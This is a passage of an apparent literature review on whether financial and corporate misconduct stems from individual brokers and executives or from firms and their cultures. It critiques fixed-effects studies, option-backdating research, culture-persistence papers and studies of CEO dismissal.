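Brokers and firms together explain at most a fifth of the variation, so the ratio compares two small numbers. Brokers can still differ greatly in risk when they explain such a small share. If one broker in twenty had a 10% risk of a complaint each year and the rest had a 0.2% risk, the average would be about 0.7%, as in the simple sample. The risky brokers would be fifty times as likely as the rest to receive a complaint in a given year, but this difference would explain only about 7% of the variation because the timing of complaints would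 still be unpredictable.

A more serious difficulty is that the model estimates thousands of constants from very few offences. In the simple sample, it estimates 4,810 constants for brokers and about 1,800 for firms from 51,395 broker-years. On the narrowest measure, those years contain only about 50 arbitration awards. Each constant can partly fit chance patterns in the data. If the recorded offences were dealt out at random among the broker-years, the model would still attribute about one-eighth of the variation to brokers and firms on average (6,610 divided by 51,395). Brokers would get about 9 percentage points of this and firms about 3.5, because there are more brokers than firms. Assadi's figures for awards are close to these, at 9.4 and 3.9.

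If offences were random, the ratio would therefore be about 2.6 in the simple sample and 3 in the better-connected one, well inside the range of two to five. A rough correction is to subtract the random shares from the estimates. On the widest measure, this leaves about 4 points for brokers and 3 for firms in the simple sample, and about 1 point for brokers and nothing for firms in the better-connected one. Assadi reports tests that reject the hypothesis that all the constants are zero. But the tests don't assess the ratio, and they are not very reliable for an outcome that is zero in more than 99% of broker-years.

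He also found that the constants for brokers and firms are negatively correlated, at between −0.39 and −0.72, and reads this as a "mismatch on ethics" in which honest brokers work for rogue firms and rogue brokers for honest ones. Such correlations can also come from limited mobility bias, which Assadi discusses. For example, two firms, A and B, might be equally honest, with only one broker in the sample who has worked at both. If she has a clean record at A and then loses a dispute at B by bad luck, the model can fit the difference only by giving B a high constant. It then has to give B's other brokers low personal constants to fit their clean records. B ends up looking like a rogue firm staffed by honest people, although it differs from A only by one unlucky dispute.

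This bias is worst where few people move, and in both samples more than half of the firms had five movers or fewer. Assadi therefore repeated the calculation for firms with more than ten movers, and separately for brokers who started after 1985, had more than ten yearly observations or had spent more than ten years in the industry. The correlation was negative each time. These checks work reasonably well for an outcome like wages, which everyone has every year, but misconduct is too rare for them to be conclusive. If eleven movers each stay at a firm for the sample's average of under five years, they provide about 52 broker-years of data, in which one would expect less than half an offence. Egan and colleagues and Gelman and Shoham also found the opposite pattern in direct counts, with offenders ending up at tolerant firms.

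The match effects deserve similar caution. They explain between 12% and 20% of the variation, more than the brokers' or the firms' constants do, but they would explain about 8% even if offences were random. The rest may be real but unrelated to ethics, because a constant for one broker at one firm absorbs anything that lasts about as long as the job, such as a bad product that draws complaints for three years, or a broker's debts. Assadi finds that mismatched pairs, particularly a "bad" broker at a "good" firm, account for more of the variation than matched pairs, but he has to classify the pairs using the same noisy broker and firm constants.

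The ratio changed little in his other checks, in which he added constants for calendar years, used standard errors that allow for uneven noise, and compared the three measures and the two samples. None of these checks changes how many constants the model has to fit. The results are also biased against the bad apple explanation, because offences often cause moves. A broker's worst year therefore tends to be the last one at the old firm, and a calmer spell at the next firm makes the old firm look worse than it was.

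The thesis therefore provides some evidence that lasting differences between brokers are at least as large as those between firms, but it doesn't show that they are twice as large, let alone five times. The within-office comparison by Egan and colleagues is better evidence that individuals matter, because it is based on far more offences and doesn't require estimating a separate constant for each person.

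### The branch manager

A broker's working environment depends as much on the particular office as on the company. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Supervisor Informal Authority and Employee Financial Misconduct*, studied the supervisors who run branch offices. They identified supervisors by an examination that qualifies people to manage a branch, and calculated the share of each branch's staff involved in misconduct each year. They then fitted the mover model with supervisors in place of brokers. Adding constants for supervisors raised the explained variation by 16%, while adding constants for firms raised it by 7%. The average branch had a misconduct rate of 1.0% a year. The gap between supervisors at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 0.75 percentage points, compared with 0.46 points for firms.

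Kowaleski and colleagues took more precautions than Assadi did. To check that the ratio didn't merely reflect the number of supervisors, they ran the same model on things that headquarters can control more tightly. The ratio fell to 0.71 for the number of staff at a branch and to 0.56 for the licences they hold. The comparison isn't perfect, because headcount is steadier than misconduct and so leaves the model less noise to fit. Dropping half of the supervisors at random didn't change the conclusion about misconduct. They also examined supervisors who moved because a branch with no recent misconduct or complaints had closed. Misconduct cannot have prompted these moves, and the ratio was still above 2.3. In the strictest test, they gave each firm a new constant every year, so that the effects of any change in its pay or controls counted toward the firm's share. The firms' share then rose to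 equal the supervisors' share, which didn't shrink.

Part of a supervisor's influence comes from choosing staff. Differences between supervisors explain over six times as much of the variation in the hiring and departure of advisers with a misconduct record as differences between firms do. When the model includes a constant for each supervisor, the link between past and current misconduct falls by more than two-thirds. Some of that fall is expected, because the constants also absorb any lasting features of the branches a supervisor runs. But it fits the paper's argument that whether past offenders offend again depends partly on how closely they are supervised. Supervisors' training may also matter. One of the industry's examinations reduced its coverage of ethics and rules in 2010, and within the same firm and year, branches whose supervisors had passed the older version had less misconduct.

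Assadi's model does not include the manager's influence. If a broker works under one manager at each firm, the manager's effect will appear as a match between broker and firm, which may be one reason Assadi's match effects are so large. Because managers have an influence, a company that hires a known offender can also affect the outcome by choosing which manager's branch the offender joins.

### Private sales and company decisions

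A broker can sell a trusting customer an unsuitable annuity without a colleague's help and against the firm's rules, and the register then records the offence under the broker's name. Assadi acknowledges that brokers' wide discretion, their frequent moves and the visibility of their offences may make individuals matter more in this industry than in others. He also cites Pierce and Snyder's study of vehicle emissions inspectors, who were more likely to cheat if they worked at a station where cheating was common.

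A company's decision to falsify its accounts or sell a car with a dangerous fuel tank differs from an adviser's misconduct because it needs the work, or at least the silence, of people in several departments, any of whom might object. It also leaves different records. If the head office of a brokerage designs a bad product and tells every branch to sell it, BrokerCheck may show several hundred offences by advisers and none by the executives who planned the campaign. If the campaign lasts two years and the firm's history covers twenty, the firm's constant will hardly reflect it.

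The brokers' shares can't be assumed to apply to executives, because most people in these samples had no authority over anyone, so their traits mainly affected their own customers. A chief executive's traits could matter far more, since they affect everyone's targets, or less, since so many others have to go along with any wrongdoing. Egan and colleagues found that, among otherwise similar firms, advisers' rate of new misconduct was 37% higher where an owner or executive had a record of misconduct, which hints that leaders' traits matter. However, they could tell from the register only who led each firm in 2015, and some of those leaders may have arrived after the misconduct the comparison links to them.

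## Does misconduct follow executives from firm to firm?

No public register lists complaints against company executives as BrokerCheck does for advisers. Researchers who follow executives between firms have mostly used published accounts, which show what a company borrows, buys and earns each year but reveal misconduct only after someone uncovers it. The evidence is therefore good on ordinary business policy but becomes more limited as the conduct gets worse.

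### Personal styles in company policy

Bertrand and Schoar matched about 600 large American companies to just over 500 managers who held top posts at two or more of them between 1969 and 1999. They counted only managers who stayed at least three years at each firm, so that each manager had time to make a difference. In 117 cases the manager was chief executive at both firms, and the rest include finance chiefs and heads of divisions.

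They first fitted the mover model without any constants for managers, then added one for each manager who had moved. On average, this raised the share of variation the model explains by more than four percentage points, after an adjustment for the number of constants. The differences between managers are also large in practical terms. A manager at the 75th percentile for acquisitions makes almost one more acquisition a year than a manager at the 25th, at firms that average about 0.8 a year.

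In a second test, Bertrand and Schoar calculated how far the first firm's policy departed from their model's prediction during each manager's stay, and how much of that departure reappeared at the second firm. For acquisitions, the carry-over was 0.49, so a manager whose first firm made two more a year than predicted would tend to make about one extra a year at the second. As a check, they repeated the calculation using the second firm's policy in the three years before the manager arrived.

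| Policy | Explained without managers | Explained with managers | Carry-over to second firm | Carry-over before arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 91% | 96% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 36% | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| Debt | 39% | 41% | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Cash holdings | 77% | 80% | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Dividends | 65% | 72% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Overheads | 46% | 83% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Return on assets | 72% | 77% | 0.31 | 0.02 |

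The two tests don't always agree. Adding managers to the model improves the fit far more for overheads than for anything else in the table, yet only about a seventh of a manager's departure from the norm on overheads reappears at the next firm. As with the constants for brokers, some of the improvement in fit may come from one-off events, so the carry-over figures are better evidence of a personal style. They are high for cash and dividends but close to zero for investment.

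### Did the manager choose the policy, or did the board?

A board may hire a manager to carry out a policy it has already chosen, so Bertrand and Schoar do not claim to measure managers' causal effect. In the last column of the table, policy changes only after the manager arrives, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. But they concede that a board could choose a policy and wait for the new manager before acting on it.

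*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) tested this by comparing two kinds of chief executive departure. Some chief executives leave for reasons unrelated to the company's plans, such as a fatal illness, while others leave because the board wants a change or the company is in trouble. If leaders imposed personal styles, company policy should shift unusually far after both kinds of departure, since the successor's style will seldom match the predecessor's. Fee and colleagues found no unusual shifts after the first kind and large shifts after the second, especially where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. They interpret this to mean that new leaders do change policy, but in ways the board expected when it hired them. They also conclude that managers do not carry styles from one employer to another, which contradicts the carry-over figures in the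 table.

The dispute is partly statistical. Bertrand and Schoar supported their results with F-tests, which check whether a group of constants improves the fit by more than chance would. Fee and colleagues consider the standard version inappropriate for this purpose. One reason for caution is that company policies change slowly. If a firm borrows heavily to build a factory and takes five years to repay the loan, its debt will be high in all five years. Treating those years as five separate observations will produce strong evidence of a "style" in whoever was in charge. Bertrand and Schoar reduced this problem by repeating their analysis with a single average for each manager at each firm, and they report that their findings held.

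An uneventful succession after a leader's death suggests that leaders seldom impose policies their boards don't want. It doesn't show that leaders are powerless, because the board still chooses the successor. The evidence on policies may not extend to misconduct. Boards approve loans, dividends and takeovers, so they know roughly what their leaders are doing in those areas, but executives don't ask the board for permission to falsify accounts. Directors may hire a chief executive to meet ambitious profit targets without knowing how he will meet them.

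Some leaders' habits also seem to form before any board chooses them. Schoar and Zuo found that chief executives who started their careers in a recession run companies more cautiously, with less investment, research spending and debt. A later board can't influence when they started work, but it can still decide whether it wants a cautious leader. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, again tracked managers between firms and found that individuals affect their companies' exposure to market-wide risk. Here too, boards can choose managers for their approach to risk.

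### Tax and financial reporting

Tax avoidance is legal, but it is closer to misconduct than dividend policy is, because aggressive schemes can turn out to be illegal. Dyreng, Hanlon and Maydew (2010), in *The Effects of Executives on Corporate Tax Avoidance*, followed 908 executives across firms and studied the share of profits each firm paid in tax. They found that individual executives had a significant effect on tax avoidance that the firm's characteristics could not explain.

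Few chief executives know enough tax law to design a scheme themselves. A 2010 research summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance suggests that executives may instead influence tax avoidance by setting the "tone at the top". If so, an executive who joins a new firm changes what its tax department thinks is expected of it, and the change might last for some time after the executive leaves.

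Finance chiefs are responsible for the accounts, so their influence should be most visible there. In *Do CFOs Have Style?*, Ge, Matsumoto and Zhang (2011) applied the same method to finance chiefs who changed firms and concluded that individual chiefs affect a range of accounting choices. In Bertrand and Schoar's data, finance chiefs had a clear effect on return on assets, which depends partly on accounting judgments, but no detectable effect on operating cash flow, which is harder to manipulate. Chief executives affected both. Finance chiefs may therefore change how a company reports its profits more than what it earns. However, the cash-flow data cover fewer company-years, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

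The findings on tax and reporting are open to the same objection about boards as those on ordinary business policy.

### Chief executives with backdated options

A share option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day the company grants the option. If a share costs 40 dollars today and cost 30 dollars three weeks ago, dating the option three weeks early is worth 10 dollars a share to the recipient. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a number of executives and directors of American companies backdated their options, often secretly and at their shareholders' expense. Some instead backdated the day they exercised their options.

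Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett (2015), in *Suspect CEOs, Unethical Culture, and Corporate Misbehavior*, used backdating as a measure of a chief executive's character. Because backdating was often secret, they inferred it from repeated signs that an executive had benefited from suspiciously good dates. Suppose a month has 20 trading days. An honestly dated grant has a 1 in 20 chance of falling on the day with the lowest price, but the chance of three in a row doing so is only 1 in 8,000.

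Using data from 1992 to 2009, researchers identified 249 chief executives they suspected of backdating stock options, about five times as many as expected by chance. About 50 of them were therefore probably just lucky, and including them would make the group look better than the real backdaters.

Biggerstaff and colleagues compared the suspects' companies with others of similar size in the same industries. Fraud occurred at 8.82% of the suspects' companies and 2.94% of the others, or about 22 cases versus 7 for every 249 executives. If the 50 suspects who were merely lucky ran companies with the normal rate of fraud, the rate for real backdaters would be a little over 10%.

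The suspects' companies also differed in less serious ways. They were 14.55% more likely to meet or just beat analysts' forecasts of quarterly profits, a common sign that managers have adjusted the figures. In those quarters they also used more discretionary accruals, accounting entries that depend on managers' judgment and raise reported profit without bringing in cash. They bought more companies, and investors responded less favourably to the announcements. The difference was larger for purchases of private companies, whose accounts outsiders can't easily inspect. Biggerstaff and colleagues suggest that such purchases could help keep a fraud going, since a buyer can use an acquired company's sales and stock to inflate its own earnings.

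These comparisons can't show whether the executives caused the misbehaviour, because a badly run company might attract backdaters. The researchers therefore examined what happened when new chief executives arrived. They used a difference-in-differences test, which subtracts the change at comparison firms from the change at the suspects' firms:

$$\text{effect} = \left(Y^{\text{suspect}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{suspect}}_{\text{before}}\right) - \left(Y^{\text{control}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{control}}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

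Here $Y$ is a measure such as the number of acquisitions. The first subtraction removes any lasting difference between the firms, and the comparison firms account for industry-wide changes. Earnings management and acquisitions rose significantly after suspect executives arrived, mainly at firms that hired them from outside. Biggerstaff and colleagues take this as evidence that leaders' ethics determine their firms' culture, and suggest that outsiders have more freedom to change the people and habits around them.

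The test supports a causal claim better than the fraud comparison does, but it covers milder conduct, since meeting a forecast by a cent and buying a private company are both legal. The 22 or so frauds are probably too few to compare the years before and after each arrival.

The study also doesn't fully test whether misconduct follows people, because it compares one company before and after an executive's arrival rather than the executive's conduct at two companies. An executive may have backdated options only at the company where the other misbehaviour occurred. Somebody there had to accept the false dates, and directors sometimes profited from backdating too, so a "suspect" label may partly reflect a lax company.

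### Could boards have wanted aggressive leaders?

The results that Biggerstaff and colleagues report could also start with a board's decision. Suppose that shareholders press a board for faster growth, so it dismisses a cautious chief executive, hires an outsider known for meeting targets and pays him largely in options. After he arrives, the company makes more acquisitions, its quarterly profits start to match the forecasts, and he backdates some of his options because nobody is checking.

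The before-and-after test cannot rule this out, because it does not control for a change in what the board wanted when it made the appointment. The concentration among outside hires also fits this explanation, since a board that wants continuity can promote someone from within. Fee and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary business policy, where large changes came mainly when the board had chosen to replace the leader.

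What happened to the suspects later fits less well with the idea that boards knew what kind of executives they were hiring. When the stock market fell in the early 2000s, companies that had hired suspects from outside were 25.4% more likely to have a severe fall in their share price, and these executives were significantly more likely to lose their jobs. Directors who had wanted an honest but ambitious leader would react this way, but so would directors who had tolerated aggressive accounting as long as it kept the share price up.

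Hiring an outsider with this kind of record is a bad sign for a company's future conduct, whether the executive brings the misconduct or the board wanted it. The two explanations lead to different predictions when the executive leaves, because a board that wanted aggressive accounting will probably hire someone similar.

### Conduct outside work

Researchers can look at leaders' private lives to avoid judging them by what their companies allowed. In a preliminary working paper, *Executives' "Off-The-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2011) compared 110 companies that American regulators had accused of accounting fraud with 110 similar companies. At the accused firms, 20% of chief executives already had a legal record when the alleged fraud began, compared with 5% at the other firms. The records included drunk driving, drug charges and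 domestic violence, but also speeding tickets.

The researchers then compared the chief executive and the finance chief at each of 75 fraud firms. Regulators were more likely to name the one with a record as a perpetrator. As with advisers in the same office, a bad culture can't explain this difference, because both executives worked at the same firm, although regulators may find it easier to build a case against some executives than others. Davidson and colleagues found no sign that executives with records were concentrated at firms with weak controls, which partly answers the objection about boards.

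They also looked at ownership of luxury goods (boats, aircraft and cars worth more than 75,000 dollars). Executives who owned them were no more likely to commit fraud personally. But the longer such a chief executive stayed, the more likely the company was to commit fraud, to make honest reporting errors and to have other insiders named in a fraud. Board monitoring weakened, and executives' pay depended more on the share price. Companies run by people with legal records changed little in these ways. These results suggest that an executive can commit misconduct personally or loosen a company's controls until other people commit it. A successor with a clean record would remove the first danger immediately but would have to rebuild the controls to remove the second.

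A legal record is still a weak basis for judging one executive. If 3% of companies commit fraud, which is about the rate among the comparison firms in the backdating study, and the figures of 20% and 5% hold generally, the chance that a chief executive with a record runs a fraudulent company is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.03}{0.20 \times 0.03 + 0.05 \times 0.97} \approx 11\%$$

The figure for an executive without a record is about 2.5%. The difference is large, but about nine out of ten executives with a record would be running honest companies. The percentages are also based on only about 22 executives with a record at the fraud firms and five or six at the others.

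### Why caught executives drop out of the data

The simplest test would be to follow executives who committed fraud at one company to their next, but few can be followed because those who are caught rarely get another senior post at a listed company. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation*, tracked 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for false accounts. By the end of the enforcement proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs. Many also faced restrictions on future employment, and 28% faced criminal charges. Financial advisers with a recent offence, by contrast, find another job in their industry almost as often as other advisers who leave their firms.

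Executives with milder blemishes on their records do move between companies. In *Executive migration*, Khan, Kalelkar and colleagues (2018) studied 268 finance chiefs who changed companies between 2002 and 2014. Share prices at the new company reacted worse to the appointment if the old company had restated its accounts, that is, corrected figures it had already published. The reaction was stronger if the finance chief had moved recently. Investors evidently suspect that bad reporting follows executives to new companies, and Khan and colleagues conclude that hiring companies see the matter differently. But the price reactions reflect investors' fears. The study does not show that these finance chiefs went on to misreport, and some restatements correct honest mistakes.

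The backdating study partly avoids this problem because it identified suspects from patterns in the dates, including people no regulator had caught. Most other research on executives covers only those who are still employable, which makes personal influence on serious misconduct look smaller than it is.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Among 1,000 executives, 50 commit fraud at every company they run and the other 950 never do. Investigators catch 60% of the frauds. At the executives' first companies, they catch 30 of the 50 offenders, and only two of those find another senior post. The 20 who escaped detection each move to a second company, where investigators catch 12 of them, along with one of the two known offenders. Although the same 50 people are responsible for every fraud, a researcher would count 13 frauds at the second companies, 12 of them by executives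 with clean records, and might conclude that the companies were to blame. A clean record would still be useful to a board, since it lowers the chance that a candidate is an offender from 5% to about 2%.

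## Does wrongdoing persist after leaders leave?

Researchers can seldom follow fraudulent executives to a second company, but the first company usually continues under someone else, so they can see whether the wrongdoing stops when the leader changes. Boards make this change fairly often. *Do Heads Roll?* (Garrett, Li and Rajgopal, 2018) examined 109 listed American companies that settled federal criminal cases between 2000 and 2014. Twenty-five replaced their chief executive in the year of the prosecution, an unusually high number because more chief executives were forced out.

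If the bad barrel explanation is right, something must pass misconduct on from one leader to the next, and culture is the usual candidate. The most direct test would be to compare the number of violations before and after a leader leaves, but most of the evidence is about culture instead.

### How long a culture lasts

In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues scored the culture of 6,917 listed companies from 2002 to 2021. They used a computer to analyze the question-and-answer part of earnings calls, in which executives discuss their results with investors and analysts. A machine-learning program built a dictionary of words associated with five values (innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork). A company's culture score for a year is the sum of its scores on the five values, and a "strong" culture here means a high total.

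Each year, the researchers sorted companies into quarters by score and followed each group for ten years. The top quarter started at an average of 23.0 and the bottom quarter at 8.8. Ten years later, the averages were 20.1 and 12.0, so 57% of the original gap remained. Most of the narrowing came in the first few years, as expected if some companies were in the top or bottom group because of one unusual year.

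Li and colleagues then used constants for firms and chief executives to divide the variation, as in the mover studies. Their fullest model explains about three-quarters of the total variation, and the last two columns of the table give shares of that explained part.

| Sample | Explained by firms alone | Explained by chief executives alone | Explained by both | Firms' share | Chief executives' share |
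|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,587 firms | 61% | 60% | 74% | 86% | 13% |
| 122 firms with movers | 73% | 59% | 74% | 95% | 1% |

The 86% in the larger sample is hard to interpret because most chief executives led only one company and many companies had the same leader throughout. A separate constant for each leader therefore fits the scores almost as well as one for each firm. In such data, the clearest sign of a leader's influence is a difference in a company's scores between successive leaders. If a company always appoints scrupulous people, their effect on its scores looks like an effect of the company itself.

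The smaller sample deals with this better because it includes 117 people who led more than one company, for at least three years each. When the model already has a constant for each firm, adding one for each leader raises the share of variation it explains only from 73% to 74%. When these executives moved, the score mostly stayed with the company. Leaders look more important for some other outcomes under the same kind of calculation. In the larger sample, they account for 45% of the explained variation in capital spending and 35% in sales.

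Culture scores can change when a new leader arrives, but not for long. After 410 departures that followed poor performance, culture shifted for two years and returned to its old level in the third. It hardly moved after deaths, illnesses and retirements. Fee and colleagues found that business policy differed similarly between the two kinds of departure. Appointing an outsider produced a small change in culture that was gone by the second year. Li and colleagues report that the old culture persisted even when half or three-quarters of the other top executives left too.

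To check whether the scores captured only a company's habits on earnings calls, Li and colleagues built a second measure from about four million employee reviews on Glassdoor. Firms accounted for over 90% of the explained variation in that measure too. Reviews of private companies, which hold no public earnings calls, also showed lasting differences.

### What founders leave behind

Li and colleagues trace much of a company's culture to its early years. For 1,236 companies that went public in 2002 or later, they compared the culture score in the year of the stock-market listing with later scores. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher at listing tended to score 0.45 standard deviations higher afterwards. No other characteristic in the model, including age, debt and profitability, was as strongly linked to later scores.

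The founder may still have been in charge during those later years, so the researchers removed every year in which they could identify a founder as chief executive or director. Early culture still predicted later culture, though its influence now faded. For each point by which a company's score exceeded that of similar companies at listing, the expected difference $t$ years later is

$$0.507 - 0.073\,\ln(1+t)$$

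This gives about 0.5 points at the start, 0.33 after ten years and 0.28 after twenty. A founder imprint of this kind would last far longer than most chief executives stay in the job.

The estimate is less certain than the formula makes it look. The median company was nine years old when it went public, so a score at listing may reflect people who joined long after the founding. Excluding founders removed only a tenth of the yearly observations. The researchers had founders' names only for companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies, so some smaller companies in the "founder-free" group probably still had their founders.

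Li and colleagues also linked early culture to founders' backgrounds. They used old census records to infer founders' ancestry from their surnames. Cultures were stronger where founders' ancestors came from countries whose people dislike uncertainty and where founders grew up in racially diverse counties, and weaker where founders had started work in a recession. A company doesn't choose its founder as a board chooses a chief executive, so these links are more likely to be causal. But most of the companies in this part of the study had gone public well before 2002, when the scores begin, so their "initial" culture is only the first one on record.

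Culture did not change significantly when a founder handed over to someone else. The researchers suggest that founders pick successors who share their values, which could explain why a company can look much the same after its founder leaves.

### Hiring, leaving and learning

A culture can outlast its members if the company keeps hiring similar people (selection), loses those who don't fit (attrition) or changes those who stay (socialization). *Set in Stone* tests all three mechanisms.

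To study how companies select leaders, Li and colleagues examined 2,942 changes of chief executive. Companies with strong cultures tended to appoint leaders whose surnames suggested origins in uncertainty-averse countries, even after accounting for the previous leader's background. Founders with such surnames also tended to have companies with strong cultures. A surname is a very rough guide to someone's values, so the researchers present the appointment finding as suggestive evidence.

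The attrition test uses cases where a leader left for reasons unrelated to performance and the board had little time to choose a successor. The further the successor's inferred background was from the predecessor's, the more likely the successor was to leave within three years. Similarly, among 1.8 million immigrant employees, those whose home country's values resembled the company's were less likely to leave.

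To test socialization, Li and colleagues followed 320 executives who had spent at least three years at one company before becoming chief executive of another. If the first company had a strong culture, the second company's score for product safety and quality tended to rise after the executive arrived. The second company's research spending and discretionary accruals were also associated with the first company's culture.

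That last result complicates the case for bad barrels, because it suggests that executives absorb a company's culture and take some of it with them when they leave. It also fits poorly with the finding that leaders account for only 1% of the explained variation in culture scores. Perhaps a new leader can change how a company makes its products or keeps its accounts without much changing how its employees talk about values.

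### Leaders who do change a culture

Some chief executives seem to have changed their companies permanently. Li and colleagues mention Satya Nadella, who encouraged more innovation at Microsoft, and James Gorman, who made Morgan Stanley more collaborative. Drawing on research into how national cultures adapt, they also suggest that new technology or regulation may loosen a company culture that has lasted for decades, because the old habits no longer suit the business.

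Two successful leaders could be exceptions, but *Steering the intangible wheel* (Li, Chen and Shen, 2024) provides broader evidence, using employee reviews to measure cultural change at S&P 1500 companies. It found that chief executives had a modest effect on cultural change, larger than the industry's but smaller than the firm's. Comparisons around changes of leader also showed a modest effect.

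The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because *Set in Stone* breaks down variation in the level of culture, while *Steering the Intangible Wheel* breaks down variation in how it changes. Suppose two companies' culture scores average 20 and 10, and each leader moves the score up or down by one point. The variance between the companies is 25 and the variance due to leaders is 1, so companies account for 25/26, or 96%, of the variation in level. Yet leaders cause every change in this example. A board would therefore learn little from the 96% about whether a new leader can improve its culture.

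### Values and misconduct

Neither study measures misconduct. Integrity is only one of the five values in *Set in Stone*, so a company can score high by talking about innovation and teamwork. Some of the persistence may come from what companies sell, since a maker of heart valves has to talk about quality whoever runs it. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating their ten-year comparison after adjusting for differences between 38 industries and several other company characteristics, and they found nearly the same pattern. But companies within such broad industries still differ a great deal.

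Some findings also suggest that the scores are a poor guide to honesty. Culture scores didn't change significantly after accounting frauds. A culture may survive even a fraud, but it could equally be that executives keep talking about integrity much as before. Founders from more religious counties set up companies with lower integrity scores, which Li and colleagues call puzzling because earlier research linked religiosity to less corporate misconduct.

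According to Li and colleagues, Xiaoding Liu measured companies' corruption culture by the cultural backgrounds of their insiders in *Corruption Culture and Corporate Misconduct* (2016), and found that companies with a stronger corruption culture were more likely to engage in misconduct. She also found evidence both that such companies select certain people and that the culture influences people directly.

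Liu's measure connects culture to wrongdoing, but it consists of the characteristics of the people in the company. If people from other backgrounds replaced all the insiders, the company's measured corruption culture would change at once, even if its incentives and controls stayed the same. Li and colleagues similarly criticize research of this kind because it cannot separate a company's norms from its insiders' own preferences. Liu's study therefore supports a link between misconduct and who works at a company, while *Set in Stone* shows that companies' talk about values outlasts their leaders. Concluding from these two findings that corrupt norms outlast corrupt leaders requires an assumption that neither study tests.

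### Misconduct after a new chief executive

Companies often dismiss the chief executive after misconduct and appoint an outsider. People commonly read this as a sign of commitment to better conduct, according to the paper *Sex, drugs, and . . . financial restatements?* (2025). Garrett and colleagues note that prosecutors' settlements seldom require a new leader. The drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb was a partial exception. After new misconduct came to light there in 2006, the monitor appointed by the federal prosecutor asked for the chief executive to be replaced.

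*Meet the new boss*, a student thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, asks directly whether dismissal reduces later violations. It covers S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2024 and takes their offences from Violation Tracker, a database of penalties against companies. The thesis uses a proportional hazards model, which estimates how likely a company that has stayed clean so far is to offend again at a given moment. In its simplest form, the model is

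$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta D}$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is the risk at time $t$ for a company that kept its chief executive, and $D$ is 1 if the company dismissed its chief executive and 0 otherwise. A negative $\beta$ would mean that dismissal lowers the risk. The thesis predicted fewer repeat offences after dismissals, particularly if the successor came from outside or had ties to a charity, but the results supported none of these predictions.

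The thesis concludes that dismissing leaders signals change without producing real reform. That is possible, but comparing companies that dismissed their leaders with companies that didn't could also hide a real benefit. Suppose companies with severe problems have a 60% chance of reoffending and companies with mild problems have a 40% chance. If boards dismiss leaders only in the severe cases, and dismissal lowers the risk to 40%, both groups will reoffend at the same rate. Penalties also often come years after the conduct, so some "repeat offences" recorded under a successor may have happened under the predecessor.

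Companies usually recover after a bad year anyway, which makes dismissing a leader look more effective than it is. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't prove that dismissal has no effect. The thesis therefore gives some reason, but not a strong one, to doubt that changing the leader reliably stops misconduct.

Whether a new leader comes from inside or outside the company may matter more in some settings than the thesis suggests. *Insider CEOs and Corporate Misconduct* (2025) covers 2,065 listed non-financial Chinese companies from 2013 to 2023. In about 70% of the yearly observations, the chief executive had previously worked at the company. Before any adjustment, companies led by these insiders had 33% fewer recorded incidents than companies led by outsiders. Accounting for the characteristics of the company and its leader reduced the gap to 20%, and accounting for industry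 and year reduced it to 17%. About half of the original gap was therefore due to differences in which companies had insiders and in which years.

Some of the remaining 17% could have the same cause, because a troubled company is more likely to look outside for a leader. The main model has no separate constant for each firm, although the result held in a version that added these constants and dropped the other controls. To account for unmeasured differences, the researchers also used the number of Confucian temples near a company's registered address. They argue that Confucian culture encourages promotion from within but has no direct effect on misconduct. The second claim is doubtful, because a moral tradition that influences whom companies promote could easily influence how honestly managers behave.

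The Chinese study compares kinds of leader and does not follow what happens after a dismissal. It argues that insiders have an advantage because they identify with the company and want to protect its name. At a company where misconduct is normal, the same loyalty might lead an insider to protect the people responsible. The study contrasts its result with that of González and colleagues (2019), who studied American price-fixing and found that promotion from within did not significantly predict violations. It suggests that price-fixing depends more on entrenched habits in the company and its industry, and less on the decisions of one executive.

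### A better reputation without better conduct

Appointing an outsider may improve a company's reputation even if it doesn't improve its conduct. Moore, Stuart and Pozner (2010), in *Avoiding the Consequences of Repeated Misconduct*, studied 141 companies that had corrected their published accounts once and 141 similar companies that had done so more than once. The paper treats these corrections as admissions of misconduct, though some may have fixed honest mistakes. Companies suffered less for a repeated admission than for a first one. They also suffered less if they had replaced the chief executive before the announcement, but only if the successor came from outside.

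Moore and colleagues attribute the first result to lower expectations, since people who already distrust a company are less shocked when it offends again. They attribute the second to blame passing to the departing leader. Once an outsider has taken over, a new admission looks like part of correcting the predecessor's wrongdoing.

Appointing an outsider sometimes does lead to reform. An honest successor who investigates the past may uncover several old violations, and the company's record will get worse while its conduct improves. But a company that changes only its leader can get the same sympathetic reaction as one that reforms. A rising share price or favourable press after an outsider's appointment is therefore no evidence that the company has reformed, and the relief from penalties may even weaken the pressure to do so.

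### Companies that offend again

Moore and colleagues cite older research suggesting that companies' past violations help predict their future ones, as they would if some companies had a lasting tendency to offend. More than half of all companies break the law at some point, and about half of those do so again. In a study of nearly 600 of the largest American companies, 38 accounted for 52% of all violations charged over two years, although the biggest companies also have the most opportunities to break rules.

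Assadi tested this at 648 brokerage firms between 1990 and 2004, counting the arbitration cases each firm lost to customers. In his main models, which account for firm size, each past loss predicted 0.6% more losses in future. These increases compound, so they come to about 2% for the average firm, which had between three and four past losses, and 82% for a firm with 100. The link weakened, and may have reversed, as more time passed since a firm's last loss.

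These results are fragile. In one of the two main versions, past losses did not predict future losses until Assadi added the time since the last loss to the model. The estimate for that variable is hard to believe because it implies that one more year without a loss cuts future losses by over 99%. This may be because the variable returns to zero in any year when a firm loses a case, which would mean it partly records the outcome it is supposed to predict.

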